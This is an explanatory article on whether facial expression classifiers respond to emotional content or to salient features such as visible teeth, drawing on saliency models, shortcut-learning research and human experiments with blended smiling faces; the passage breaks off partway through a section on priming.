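# Do Facial Expression Classifiers Read Emotion or Conspicuous Features? Visual Saliency and Affective Content in Machines and People

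## What it means to read a face by a shortcut

A facial expression classifier is a program that takes an image of a face and outputs an emotion label, such as "happy" or "angry", or a score for how pleasant and how tense the face looks. Vision-language models, general models that take images and text and answer in text, can do the same when asked which emotion a face shows. High accuracy on ordinary photographs does not show which parts of the image a model used to reach its answer.

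Calvo, Fernández-Martín and Nummenmaa (2012), in *Perceptual, categorical, and affective processing of ambiguous smiling facial expressions*, made blended faces with angry eyes and a broad, open smile that showed the teeth. They cut two photographs of the same actor along a horizontal line through the bridge of the nose, joined the upper half of the angry pose to the lower half of the happy one, and smoothed the seam. A person might call such a face happy because of the grin, or might find it false or mocking. Del Líbano, Calvo and colleagues (2018), in *Discrimination between smiling faces*, ran faces of this design through FACET, a commercial classifier that gives each of seven emotions an evidence score, the base-10 logarithm of the odds that the expression is present. A score of 0 means even odds and a score of 1 means ten to one. If the angry-eyed smile gets a high score for joy, the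 program may be combining information from the whole face and giving the smile more weight than the brows, or it may be responding to a bright, toothy mouth and little else. An ordinary happy face can't show which is happening, because both would produce the same output.

Both are possible because of how developers train these programs. Calvo and Nummenmaa (2016), in *Perceptual and affective mechanisms in facial expression recognition*, describe EMPATH, an early neural network model of expression recognition. Its first stage filters the image roughly as cells in the early visual cortex do, its second compresses the result, and its third assigns one of six emotion labels. When the network outputs "happy" for a face labeled "sad", the training algorithm adjusts the connection strengths to reduce the error. Newer networks learn their own filters, but developers still train them on labeled images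 by correcting their errors.

Annotators label a photograph by choosing a word for the expression, or, in posed collections, the label is the expression the photographer asked the actor to make. Neither method records what the person in the picture felt. The classifier is trained to match a human judgement about an image, which reflects the annotators' habits. Calvo and Nummenmaa report that viewers who see a photograph of a mixed expression without context tend to go by its most distinctive cue, and that viewers who can answer freely often name several emotions for one face, whereas a fixed list forces them to pick one. A classifier that relies on the mouth may therefore have accurately learned how its annotators judged faces.

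### Saliency, diagnostic value, affective content and felt emotion

The smile on the blended face has several properties that are easy to confuse. One is its visual saliency, which is how much a region of an image stands out by contrast, orientation and energy, regardless of what the region means. White teeth between dark lips are salient, and so is a sticking plaster on the forehead.

A smile is also diagnostic, meaning that it occurs mostly with one expression and so predicts the label. Calvo and Nummenmaa call this "distinctiveness" and report that the smile is the only facial feature that goes systematically and uniquely with happiness, while other features overlap to some extent across expressions. The plaster is salient but has no diagnostic value, while slightly raised cheeks can be diagnostic but hardly salient. An open smile is both highly salient and highly diagnostic, so researchers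 cannot tell from ordinary photographs which property a viewer or a program depends on.

Affective content is how pleasant or unpleasant a face appears, which psychologists call valence, and how calm or tense it appears, which they call arousal. A sad face is unpleasant and fairly low in arousal, a fearful face is unpleasant and high in arousal, and a surprised face is high in arousal and near the middle of the valence scale. The simplest way to measure affective content is to ask people, as Del Líbano and colleagues did when they had 100 students rate how negative or positive each face looked on a scale from 1 to 9. Another way is priming, in which a viewer sees a face they have been told to ignore and then judges whether a second picture is pleasant. If the face has already called up something pleasant, the viewer judges a pleasant picture faster.

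Valence ratings are more dependable than arousal ratings. In the studies that Calvo and Nummenmaa review, people consistently rate happy faces as the most pleasant. Happy faces score higher on arousal than angry and fearful ones in some studies, the same in others, and lower in others still. Human valence ratings are therefore a firmer standard than arousal ratings for testing a classifier's output.

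Affective content is also distinct from the category word. Calvo and Nummenmaa conclude that people extract valence early and unintentionally, but that it contributes little to naming the specific expression. Part of their evidence is that computer models with no affective component reproduce several human patterns. For example, fear is the hardest expression for the models, and they often confuse it with surprise. The models do not reproduce the human advantage for happy faces, however. EMPATH reached 100% on happy faces but also on surprised and disgusted ones, which led to saliency and distinctiveness being added to the account. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a ceiling of 100% could hide an advantage. Calvo and Nummenmaa limit their conclusion to laboratory tasks with posed photographs and expect affect to matter more in daily life. But in those tasks, a correct "happy"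 from a person or a machine is poor evidence that affective content played any part in the answer.

Researchers can describe a face without naming an emotion by using action units, the numbered movements in the Facial Action Coding System, which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. Unit 12 pulls the lip corners up and back, unit 6 raises the cheeks, and unit 4 lowers the brow. A smile that combines 12 with 6 is called a Duchenne smile, and observers tend to rate it as more authentic than a smile with 12 alone. An angry-eyed smile combines 12 with a frowning brow.

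The expression in a photograph may not match what the person feels. People smile out of politeness, embarrassment or contempt, as Del Líbano and colleagues point out, and happy people do not always smile. Psychologists disagree about how much a face reveals emotion. On the categorical view, which goes back to Ekman, each of six basic emotions has a characteristic facial configuration from which observers can recognise it. James Russell and Lisa Feldman Barrett doubt that link. They think a perceiver first registers valence and arousal, then constructs an emotion category from context and available words. Calvo and Nummenmaa note that a theorist who follows Ekman can therefore speak of accurate recognition, while a constructionist can speak only of agreement on an interpretation.

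Observers' agreement with the predicted label is generally above 70% for posed expressions, but it ranged from 15% to 63% in six studies of spontaneous expressions that Calvo and Nummenmaa list. Studies in natural settings also found only weak correlations between felt emotion and facial expression. Classifiers can be tested without settling the dispute over whether expressions reveal felt emotion, provided that "affective" refers to how the face appears, because both sides can collect valence ratings. A program that outputs "happy" for the polite smile of a miserable person has not necessarily taken a shortcut, since its output may match the face's appearance exactly.

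### Computing a saliency map

Saliency has the advantage that a program can calculate it from the image alone. *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis* (Itti, Koch and Niebur, 1998) describes the classic algorithm, which is modelled on the early stages of primate vision. It represents a colour image at nine scales, each smaller and more blurred than the last, from full size down to 1/256 of the original width and height. At these scales it extracts intensity (the mean of the red, green and blue values), colour (red against green, blue against yellow) and local orientation (the response of filters tuned to edges at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees).

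It then compares fine scales with coarse ones. For intensity the formula is

I(c, s) = | I(c) ⊖ I(s) |

where c, the "centre", is one of three fine scales, s, the "surround", is three or four steps coarser, and ⊖ stands for point-by-point subtraction after the program has enlarged the coarse image to fit the fine one. The difference is large only where a spot differs from its neighbourhood. Six pairs of scales yield six maps for intensity, 12 for colour and 24 for orientation, 42 in all.

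Most of these maps contain little of interest, so the algorithm gives more weight to those in which one thing stands out. It rescales each map to a common range, finds the highest peak M and the average m of the other local peaks, and multiplies the map by (M − m)². On a range from 0 to 10, a map with one peak of 10 and other peaks averaging 2 gets a factor of 64, while a map whose other peaks average 9 gets a factor of 1. The algorithm then adds up the maps within each channel, applies the same weighting again and averages the three channels. The model predicts that attention goes first to the highest point of the result.

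Calvo and colleagues applied a later toolkit of this type to their face stimuli. They describe it as working from local contrast, orientation and "energy", whereas the channels of the 1998 model are intensity, colour and orientation.

Itti and Koch (2001), in *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention*, stress that saliency in this sense does not depend on the viewer's task, and that a feature's contrast with its surroundings matters more than its absolute strength. Their example is a red dinner jacket among black tuxedos. Likewise, the relative saliency of the eyes can change when only the mouth changes, so Calvo and colleagues computed saliency for the eye and mouth regions within the whole face. For the same reason, cropping a face or covering part of it alters the saliency of what remains.

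An attribution map looks much like a saliency map, a heat map laid over a face, but it depends on a particular model. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that methods such as Layerwise Relevance Propagation and Integrated Gradients score each input feature by how strongly it contributed to the model's decision. Two classifiers can therefore have different attribution maps for the same photograph, while its saliency map stays the same. Many machine-learning papers nevertheless call attribution maps "saliency maps", which can lead readers to assume wrongly that a mouth highlighted on an attribution map is visually conspicuous. The mouth may be highlighted because the teeth are bright or because the lip corners turn up, and the map alone does not distinguish the two.

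### Shortcuts, and why the smile is a hard case

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which gives this definition, illustrates it with a toy example of a small network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at top right or bottom left, and the moons at top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when position no longer matched shape, because it had learned position. It could also have used shape, or counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules work on images with the original arrangement, so testing on those images can't show which one a network has learned.

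Developers normally test a classifier on images randomly held back from the same collection as its training images. If nearly every happy face in that collection shows its teeth, a classifier can score well whether it uses the whole face or only the teeth. Geirhos and colleagues recommend testing on data that differ systematically from the training data, including cue-conflict images, in which two cues suggest different answers. When a picture combines a cat's shape with an elephant's skin texture, standard networks classify it as an elephant, while people call it a cat. The angry-eyed smile is a cue-conflict image of a face.

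Most of the well-known shortcuts rely on something outside the object. Networks have labelled cows by the grass around them, and one network classified chest X-rays partly by a metal token that identified the hospital. Relying on grass is plainly an error because it is not part of the cow. But a smile is part of a happy expression, and a classifier that ignored the mouth would be a bad one. The cat with elephant skin is a closer parallel, because texture is an attribute of cats. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the mistake is to treat one attribute as if it defined the object. Psychologists even use the word "shortcut" approvingly, as when Calvo and Nummenmaa describe the smile as a quick and reliable shortcut for recognising happiness.

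How much reliance would be too much? Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, give a precise answer for artificial data. They separate a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. When two predictive features are correlated, even the best possible classifier puts some weight on the less predictive one. They therefore define shortcut bias as a difference:

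bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

When two features each indicated the correct label 90% of the time, the networks relied more on whichever was more available. When one feature had 64 times the amplitude of the other, the networks were biased toward it even when it indicated the correct label only 85% of the time, compared with 90% for the other. In an image version, where the colours of a circle and a square indicated the label, a standard vision network over-relied on the larger shape even when it was less predictive.

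An open, toothy mouth covers much of a face, so these results make it plausible that classifiers over-rely on it, but they do not establish this. Availability to a network also differs from visual saliency, because a large, even patch of colour can be easy for a network to use and still score low on an Itti and Koch map. The subtraction in the formula also requires an optimal classifier, which Hermann and colleagues could compute because they had generated the data, but which nobody has for faces.

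Researchers can separate a cue from the emotional content of a face and record the output. If the output still follows the cue, reliance on that cue is a shortcut. Researchers can keep the cue and change the content, as in a blended face with a smile but a different expression around it, or keep the content and remove the cue, as in a happy face with closed lips that hide the teeth. Benchmarks sorted by visible teeth use the latter method to test vision-language models.

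The criterion's weak point is the word "content". Geirhos and colleagues require a good test to have a well-defined intended solution, and a blended face has none. Calvo and colleagues scored "not happy" as the correct response to every blend, but a defender of the classifier could reply that a grin under a frown is still partly a happy face, so the output did follow the content. The best answer to that objection is an independent measure of affective content. Calvo and colleagues had one in priming, where genuinely happy faces sped up judgements of pleasant scenes and the blends did not. The strength of the evidence also depends on the eyes. Del Líbano and colleagues note that across earlier experiments people were least likely to mistake a smile for happiness when the eyes were angry and most likely when they were neutral or surprised. Since people often make the same mistake, a classifier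 that outputs "happy" for a smile with neutral eyes gives much weaker evidence of a shortcut than one that does so for a smile with angry eyes.

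## How paired stimuli separate saliency from valence

In everyday photographs, conspicuous mouths and pleasant expressions usually occur together, because people often show their teeth when they smile and close their mouths when their faces are neutral. A paired-stimulus design adds faces that have only one of these properties. A closed-lip smile is pleasant but inconspicuous, and an angry snarl with bared teeth is conspicuous but unpleasant. Together with an open smile and a closed-mouth angry face, these fill a two-by-two table of saliency and valence.

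Let y stand for a classifier's response to a face, such as the percentage it assigns to "happy". The first subscript is 1 if the mouth is conspicuous and 0 if it is not, and the second is 1 if the expression is pleasant and 0 if it is not. An open smile is then y₁₁, a closed smile y₀₁, toothy anger y₁₀ and closed-mouth anger y₀₀. Three quantities describe the responses:

effect of saliency = ½ [(y₁₁ − y₀₁) + (y₁₀ − y₀₀)]

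effect of valence = ½ [(y₁₁ − y₁₀) + (y₀₁ − y₀₀)]

interaction = (y₁₁ − y₀₁) − (y₁₀ − y₀₀)

The effect of saliency is the average change in output when only the conspicuousness of the mouth changes, and the effect of valence is the average change when only pleasantness changes. The interaction is how much more a conspicuous mouth adds to the output for a pleasant face than for an unpleasant one.

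Adding the first two formulas gives y₁₁ − y₀₀, the difference between the scores for an open smile and a closed-mouth angry face. A test that uses only those two faces therefore measures the sum of the saliency and valence effects and can't separate them. Subtracting the valence effect from the saliency effect gives y₁₀ − y₀₁, the difference between the scores for a snarl and a closed smile. If a classifier gives the snarl a higher "happy" score, saliency affects its output more than valence does.

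The table below applies the formulas to three classifiers. All the numbers are invented.

| Invented classifier | Open smile (y₁₁) | Closed smile (y₀₁) | Toothy anger (y₁₀) | Closed-mouth anger (y₀₀) | Saliency effect | Valence effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows saliency | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows valence | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Mixes the two | 90 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 25 | 55 | 30 |

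All three classifiers score 90 on the open smile and 10 on closed-mouth anger, so only the closed-mouth smile and the angry face with teeth showing distinguish them. In the mixed classifier, teeth add 40 points to a smile and 10 to an angry face. The average effect of 25 points describes neither case well, so researchers also need to estimate the interaction.

An interaction also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose that showing the teeth multiplies the odds of "happy" by nine for every face. The probability of "happy" would rise from 50% to 90% for a closed-mouth smile and from 1.2% to about 10% for a closed-mouth angry face, an interaction of roughly 31 percentage points. On a log-odds scale like FACET's, both faces would rise by 0.95, so the interaction would be zero.

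The same reasoning works for subjects who cannot answer questions. In *Toothiness*, Barrett describes a 1985 experiment in which Rose Caron, Albert Caron and Rose Myers showed each infant a toothy scowl, a closed-mouth smile or a closed-mouth scowl until the infant got used to it. All the infants then saw a toothy smile. Infants look longer at what is new to them, so if they had registered the emotion, the two groups used to scowls should have looked longer. Instead, the two groups used to closed mouths looked longer.

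### Which pairs break the link

The simplest manipulation is to replace a neutral mouth with an open smile, but this changes three properties at once. When Calvo and colleagues did it, the saliency score of the mouth region rose from 2.52 to 8.62. The new mouth was also far more diagnostic of happiness, and it made the face look more pleasant. If a classifier's output moves toward "happy", any of the three changes could be responsible. Other pairs change fewer properties.

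| Change to the face | Saliency of the mouth | Diagnostic value of the mouth | Pleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a neutral mouth to an open smile | rises | rises | rises |
| From a closed smile to an open smile | rises | may rise | may change |
| From closed-mouth anger to toothy anger | rises | may change | may fall |
| From happy to angry eyes above the same open smile | about the same | the same | falls |
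| More contrast in the mouth region alone | rises | the same | about the same |

Photographs for the pairs with and without teeth already exist. *Furious snarling* (Wirth and Wentura, 2018) used NimStim, a set of posed photographs, because everyone in it poses each expression with the mouth both open and closed. Some experiments use NimStim photographs for only half of the two-by-two table. *Distractor Dwelling, Skipping, and Revisiting Determine Target Absent Performance in Difficult Visual Search* used angry faces with and without visible teeth, and *Contributions of distractor dwelling, skipping, and revisiting to age differences in visual search* used smiles with and without them. Either half measures the effect of teeth within one expression, but not the effect of valence or the interaction between the two.

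*Effects of Closed Mouth vs. Exposed Teeth on Facial Expression Processing* (Brunet and Ackerman, 2025) tested every combination of three expressions (fearful, happy and neutral) and two mouth states (closed and with teeth exposed), using 288 photographs balanced for gender and ethnicity. The 42 participants judged the gender of each face while electrodes recorded the N170, an electrical brain response that peaks about 170 milliseconds after a face appears. Exposed teeth enlarged the N170 (p = 0.003), with no sign of an interaction between teeth and expression (p = 0.85). Brunet and Ackerman conclude that expression does not affect the size of the N170, but the p value for expression was 0.059, so the evidence for that conclusion is much weaker than the evidence that teeth matter.

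Other pairs share a mouth but differ in the eyes. Calvo and colleagues combined the same smile with six kinds of non-happy eyes, and the mouth's saliency score stayed between 8.60 and 9.05, compared with 8.89 in the genuine happy faces. If a classifier's output changes with the eyes, it must be using more than the mouth. If the output stays the same, the classifier relies on the mouth, but these pairs cannot show whether it does so because the mouth is salient or because it is diagnostic.

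To separate saliency from valence, an experimenter has to change how salient a smile is without changing the expression, for instance by altering the contrast. Tholl, Sojer and colleagues (2024), in *How to elicit a negative bias?*, raised or lowered the contrast of grey photographs by 25% and crossed this with happy, fearful and neutral expressions. Their 66 participants classed each face as positive, neutral or negative. Higher contrast made them about 50 milliseconds faster on fearful faces and about 60 milliseconds slower on neutral ones, with no significant change on happy ones. These differences roughly cancelled out, so contrast had no significant effect on speed when averaged over all the faces. The effect of contrast appeared only when it was analysed together with expression.

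Tholl and colleagues changed the contrast of the whole picture, including the hair, which is not the same as making the mouth more salient. In the Itti and Koch algorithm, raising a grey image's contrast evenly multiplies every difference between centre and surround by the same factor, which the algorithm removes when it rescales each map. The saliency map therefore stays the same unless some pixels reach pure black or white. To make the mouth more salient, an experimenter must raise the contrast of the mouth alone.

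Changing colour is a riskier way to separate saliency from valence. In a second task, Tholl and colleagues changed colour saturation by 50% and found that participants recognised happy faces more slowly when the colours were weak. They point out that viewers associate redder skin with health and pale skin with fear, so the change may also have altered how pleasant the faces looked.

### What the controls assume

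Turning a face upside down keeps its teeth, brows and local contrasts but makes it harder for people to combine them into a whole. Saliency hardly changes, because a half turn doesn't change the orientation of any edge. Calvo and colleagues reason that a judgement unaffected by inversion depends on single features, while one that inversion slows depends on how the features fit together. But this reasoning relies on a belief about human vision. A classifier trained only on upright faces may fail on an inverted one because it has never learned to recognise upside-down lips, so a drop in its score would not show that it normally combines the mouth with the eyes.

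Reversing a photograph's contrast produces a negative, in which the teeth are dark and the brightness of the surrounding skin is also reversed. The Itti and Koch formula uses the absolute difference between centre and surround, so a greyscale picture and its negative have the same intensity map. A classifier that responds to conspicuousness should therefore give both the same score, while one that responds to white patches should score them differently. This test works only if the classifier still processes the negative as a face, which is doubtful if it was trained only on ordinary photographs.

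Matching luminance removes differences in overall brightness. Elsherif, Saban and Rotshtein (2017), in *The perceptual saliency of fearful eyes and smiles*, gave all their images the same mean brightness and contrast. *Inter-trial priming does not affect attentional priority in asymmetric visual search* matched both measures between each person's angry and neutral faces. A classifier then cannot succeed by responding to overall brightness. It can still respond to teeth, because two pictures with the same average brightness may have their bright pixels in different places. Matching can even create a difference. Tholl and colleagues cite an argument that fearful faces often have higher contrast than neutral ones because of how researchers normalised the images.

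Scrambling can be mild or severe. Elsherif and colleagues cut each face into three strips, containing the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and changed their order. They expected people to detect an expressive feature equally well in normal and scrambled faces if it stood out for visual reasons. This assumes that only a normally arranged face conveys a real emotion, but a grin on a separate strip is still recognisable as a grin. A classifier that outputs "happy" for such a face may be responding to the grin's saliency or its diagnostic value.

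The severe form, Fourier phase scrambling, breaks a picture into waves of different widths and orientations and shifts them at random. Calvo and colleagues used it to make the masks that replaced the faces after a brief display. Because it preserves the picture's overall energy but destroys the mouth, researchers can use it to test whether general texture is enough for a classifier, but not to test whether visible teeth are enough.

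Another control matches the amount of visual change. An expression moves parts of the face away from their neutral positions, and a viewer might notice that change without registering the emotion. *Neuroticism Delays Detection of Facial Expressions* marked 79 points on each face and created "anti-expressions" by moving each point as far from neutral as the real expression did, but in the opposite direction. None of the faces showed teeth. The control assumes that equal distances are equally noticeable and that an anti-expression conveys no emotion of its own.

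Researchers can also match pairs on ratings, as Calvo and colleagues did for the scenes in their priming experiments. Pleasant scenes with smiling people averaged 7.72 for pleasantness on a nine-point scale, and pleasant scenes without smiles averaged 7.57. Faces are harder to match. In the Karolinska Directed Emotional Faces, a widely used set of posed photographs, angry faces with exposed teeth average 5.94 out of 9 for intensity, against 5.42 for those without. Wirth and Wentura consider it hardly possible to match the two kinds on intensity, particularly when both sets show the same people.

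A deeper problem is that teeth may influence the ratings themselves. If visible teeth make a smile look more pleasant, an open smile can match a closed one only if something else about it is less pleasant, which introduces a new difference between the pair. *Dynamic properties of successful smiles* found that showing more teeth improved smiles with a larger mouth angle and extent but worsened those with a smaller angle and extent. Teeth therefore contribute to affective content as well as saliency, and no selection of photographs will completely remove that overlap.

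A weaker form of matching compares whole sets of faces. *“Finding an Emotional Face” Revisited* balanced the proportion of exposed teeth across angry, happy and fearful faces until the differences were not statistically significant. Exposed teeth are then no longer a good predictor of the category, but individual faces remain unmatched, and a non-significant result from a small set does not prove that the proportions are equal.

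### Changing the question instead of the face

Researchers can also ask different questions about the same picture. The saliency, lighting and any flaws in the image stay the same, so a difference between the answers must come from the question.

Calvo and colleagues showed 60 students happy, angry, fearful and disgusted faces for between 20 and 100 milliseconds. One group judged whether the mouth was smiling, another whether the face was happy, and another whether the expression was pleasant. Every face had an open mouth with visible teeth, so viewers could not answer just by checking for teeth. But every smiling face was also happy and pleasant, and the researchers acknowledge that viewers could have used the smile to answer all three questions. Faces for which the answers differ are more informative. For example, viewers should judge that a mouth smiling under angry eyes is smiling but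 that the expression is not pleasant.

Elsherif and colleagues asked only about a visual feature. People had to report whether eyes, or in one experiment a mouth, were present in a briefly shown image, whatever the expression. If expressive features stand out for visual reasons, they should be easier to detect even when emotion has no bearing on the task. Elsherif and colleagues also separated the ability to detect a feature from a general readiness to say yes, using a measure from signal detection theory:

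d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here a hit is a "yes" when the feature is present, a false alarm is a "yes" when it is absent, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Someone with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2. Someone with 93% hits and 31% false alarms has about the same d′, because they say yes more readily but are no better at telling the images apart. d′ can also show whether a classifier recognises happy faces well or merely outputs "happy" often.

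Researchers can ask a vision-language model about both the facial features and the pleasantness of the expression in the same image. If the model correctly identifies a smile and a frown but still labels the expression pleasant, it has detected the features but failed to combine them. Researchers can't ask a conventional classifier new questions, but some programs report action units or valence alongside the emotion label, and researchers can compare those outputs.

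### Flaws in the stimuli

A blended face may look odd for reasons unrelated to saliency or valence. The genuine happy faces used by Calvo and colleagues had no seam, so any response to the seam in the blends would be mistaken for a response to the mismatched eyes. A fairer comparison would use happy faces made from two photographs of the same person smiling. This is feasible because their faces came from the Karolinska set, which has two photographs of each pose. Even a seamless blend would be anatomically inconsistent, because a broad smile normally raises the cheeks and changes the skin under the eyes, and the upper half of an angry face lacks those changes.

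Some cells of the table are hard to fill. Calvo and colleagues had to exclude sad faces from their experiment with the three questions because none showed teeth. In *Remembering Who Was Where*, a study of memory for faces, all the happy faces showed teeth and none of the angry faces did. Those are the two ordinary cells, and the difference between them is the sum of the saliency and valence effects. Adding angry faces that show teeth would make it possible to measure the effect of teeth among angry faces and the effect of expression among faces that show teeth. Measuring the interaction would also require closed-mouth smiles.

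Intensity is a problem even when a study includes every combination of expression and mouth. Brunet and Ackerman's study did, but it did not control how intense the expressions were, and they note that open-mouthed versions may convey stronger emotion. They suggest using AI-generated faces to vary teeth and intensity separately, though researchers must still check that each edit changes only the intended feature.

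Because saliency scores are relative within a face, adding a smile also makes a frown less conspicuous. Calvo and colleagues found that angry eyes scored 2.21 in the original angry faces but only 0.52 above a smiling mouth. The scores also depend on the algorithm, and other researchers measure conspicuousness differently. Elsherif and colleagues used the power of a feature's low spatial frequencies, which carry its coarse pattern of light and dark. The review *Emotions and personality traits as high-level factors in visual attention* describes a comparison of faces on luminance, contrast density, global energy, and similarity of colour and texture. Two mouths that match on one of these measures may differ on another, so a claim about saliency is more secure when several measures agree.

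### When the subject is a classifier

A classifier has no reaction time that reveals how hard a face was to judge, so the priming and speed measures from the human experiments have no direct counterpart. Researchers can instead take the difference between its graded scores for the two faces in a pair and put these differences into the formulas.

Researchers should look at all the outputs, because many classifiers force their emotion percentages to add up to 100. Teeth might then lower the "happy" score only because they raise the "fear" score. Image preparation also matters, because a program that standardises each picture's brightness and contrast may remove a change in overall contrast before it reaches the network.

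A conventional classifier with fixed settings does not learn during the test and gives the same output each time it receives the same image. *Negative and Positive Bias for Emotional Faces* repeats Becker and Rheem's advice to vary the faces in search experiments so that participants cannot learn to rely on a low-level feature. Such a classifier doesn't need this precaution, but a vision-language model could pick up a pattern from earlier images in a conversation, so each face should be shown in a new conversation. The model's answers may also vary between runs and with the wording of the question, so repeated trials are necessary.

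The main advantage of testing a program is that it can be tested on many more pairs than people can. If the difference within pairs has a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over 24 independent pairs has a standard error of about 4 points, and 2,400 pairs reduce it to 0.4. A hundred edits of the same 24 people are not 2,400 independent pairs, because a quirk of one person's mouth would recur in every edit of that person. With so many pairs, even a trivial effect can be statistically significant, so the size of the saliency effect relative to the valence effect is more informative than its p value.

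## Human experiments with mixed faces and priming

Parovel and Guidi (2026), in *A smiling mouth expression modulates gaze appearance*, trace the method of joining halves of different expressions to Dunlap (1927), whose work suggested that the lower half of the face is critical for recognising positive expressions. They also describe the composite faces of Calder and colleagues (2000), who found that people rely more on the upper half to recognise anger, fear and sadness, and more on the lower half to recognise happiness and disgust. Mismatched halves made the emotion much harder to identify, which suggests that viewers merge the two halves into a new whole.

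A smile with angry eyes therefore combines the most informative half of an angry face with the most informative half of a happy one. In 2012, Calvo and colleagues used this blend and five others to find out how a smile affects whether people notice it, whether they call the face happy, and whether they register something pleasant.

### How often a smile makes a face "happy"

In their first experiment, Calvo and colleagues showed 50 psychology students 312 faces of 24 people, with 24 faces for each of seven ordinary expressions and six blends. Each face stayed on the screen until the student pressed a key for "happy" or "not happy". Half of the students saw the faces upright and half saw them upside down. Nobody told the students that some faces were composites. The table gives the results for upright faces, along with the saliency of the mouth.

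| Eyes | "Happy" without a smile | "Happy" with a smile | Mouth saliency without a smile | Mouth saliency with a smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 1% | 33% | 3.74 | 8.83 |
| Disgusted | 2% | 39% | 6.06 | 8.87 |
| Sad | 1% | 40% | 2.10 | 9.02 |
| Fearful | 2% | 41% | 4.36 | 9.05 |
| Surprised | 9% | 44% | 5.93 | 8.60 |
| Neutral | 3% | 49% | 2.52 | 8.62 |
| Happy | not tested | 96% | not tested | 8.89 |

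Adding a smile raised the share of "happy" answers by 32 to 46 percentage points, depending on the eyes. But if viewers had judged by the mouth alone, they would have called each blend happy 96% of the time, and they rejected the angry-eyed smile on two-thirds of trials. Rejecting it also took effort, with a correct "not happy" answer taking 779 milliseconds, compared with 540 for an ordinary angry face.

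Calvo and colleagues conclude that people tend to call blends happy because the smile is salient. They had reason to expect this, because Calvo and Nummenmaa (2008) had found that modelled saliency predicts which expressions people detect fastest in visual search. The scores in the table only partly support the conclusion. The mouth is about equally salient in all six blends (8.81 on average), so its saliency can't explain why viewers accepted smiles with neutral eyes about 1.5 times as often as smiles with angry eyes.

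The faces without smiles are a better test of saliency. Disgusted and surprised mouths have saliency scores of about 6, more than twice that of neutral mouths, yet viewers called these faces happy only 2% and 9% of the time. For viewers to see a face as happy, a conspicuous mouth also had to be shaped like a smile. Saliency may have helped viewers notice the smile quickly, but the smile's diagnostic value must have determined their answer. Closed-lip smiles under the same eyes would have helped separate these effects, but every smile in the experiment showed teeth.

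The lower half of a smiling blend also includes the raised cheeks of the happy pose, because the cut ran through the bridge of the nose. When Del Líbano and colleagues measured blends of the same design with FACET, the score for raised cheeks was not significantly lower under angry, disgusted, sad or neutral eyes than in genuine happy faces. Some of the 32 points that the smile adds to an angry-eyed face may therefore come from the cheeks.

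It is tempting to compare those 32 points with the 63 that happy eyes add, since replacing the angry eyes above a smile with happy ones raises the share of "happy" answers from 33% to 96%. On that comparison the eyes would matter twice as much as the mouth. But the first figure comes from faces with angry eyes and the second from faces that already smile. A fair comparison needs all four combinations, and Calvo and colleagues did not test happy eyes above a mouth that is not smiling. If *h* is the unknown percentage of "happy" answers to that face, with angry halves as the alternative, the formulas for a two-by-two table give:

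effect of the smile = ½ [(96 − h) + (33 − 1)] = 64 − h/2

effect of happy eyes = ½ [(96 − 33) + (h − 1)] = 31 + h/2

The smile has the larger effect if *h* is below 33, and the eyes do if it is above 33. Evidence from half-faces is mixed. Del Líbano and colleagues mention an earlier study in which 81% of participants correctly identified happy eyes when they saw only the upper half of the face for 150 milliseconds. But the studies that Calvo and Nummenmaa review show that people recognise a happy face as well from the mouth region as from the whole face, and much less well from the eye region. Neither result comes from faces whose eyes and mouth showed different expressions. The mouth probably matters more than the eyes for the answer "happy", but this experiment alone does not establish that.

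The percentages also depend on the mix of faces. Only 24 of the 312 faces were genuinely happy, so viewers who expected to use both keys about equally often may have accepted more blends as happy. Viewers may also have learned from the 144 blends not to trust a smile, which would have had the opposite effect. The 33% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often people would misread such a face in ordinary life. The percentages are more useful for comparing one kind of eyes with another.

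Turning the faces upside down hardly changed how often viewers accepted the blends as happy. They accepted 32% of smiles with angry eyes and 48% of those with neutral eyes, and these "happy" answers were no slower than before. Correct "not happy" answers took longer, increasing from 779 to 952 milliseconds for angry-eyed smiles. Calvo and colleagues infer that viewers who accept a blend rely on the smile as a single feature, while those who reject it have combined the mouth with the eyes. But if inversion disrupts this combining, viewers should have accepted more of the upside-down blends, and they didn't. They may have compensated by looking longer, since there was no time limit.

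Inversion left the percentages of "happy" answers to blends unchanged, but it reduced "happy" answers to genuine happy faces from 96% to 85%. If these count as hits and "happy" answers to angry-eyed smiles count as false alarms, d′ falls from about 2.2 for upright faces to 1.5 for inverted ones. For neutral-eyed smiles, it falls from about 1.8 to 1.1. These values are rough because they come from group averages, but they suggest that viewers were worse at telling happy faces from blends when both were upside down. The drop for genuine happy faces is also evidence against the idea that viewers needed only the smile to call a face happy, since the smile was still there.

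### Registering a smile without registering pleasure

A viewer who calls a face "happy" may have recognised the smiling mouth without registering anything pleasant. Calvo and colleagues used priming to separate the two. In their second experiment, 80 students judged whether photographs of scenes were pleasant or unpleasant. Before each scene, a face appeared for 150 milliseconds. It was neutral, happy, or a mix of a smiling mouth with neutral, sad or angry eyes. The scene began 170, 340, 550 or 800 milliseconds after the face did, with 20 students at each delay.

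A happy face might speed up the answer "pleasant" because the face itself is pleasant (affective priming), or merely because the viewer sees one smile after another (perceptual priming). The researchers therefore used 12 pleasant scenes with smiling people and 12 with people who were not smiling, matched for pleasantness. If a happy face speeds up judgements of the scenes without smiles, a shared smile cannot be the reason. The third experiment tested perceptual priming with the same faces, scenes and delays. Another 80 students reported whether anyone in the scene was smiling, which they could do without judging whether the scene was pleasant.

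The size of either effect is a difference between two average response times:

priming score = time after a neutral face − time after the other face

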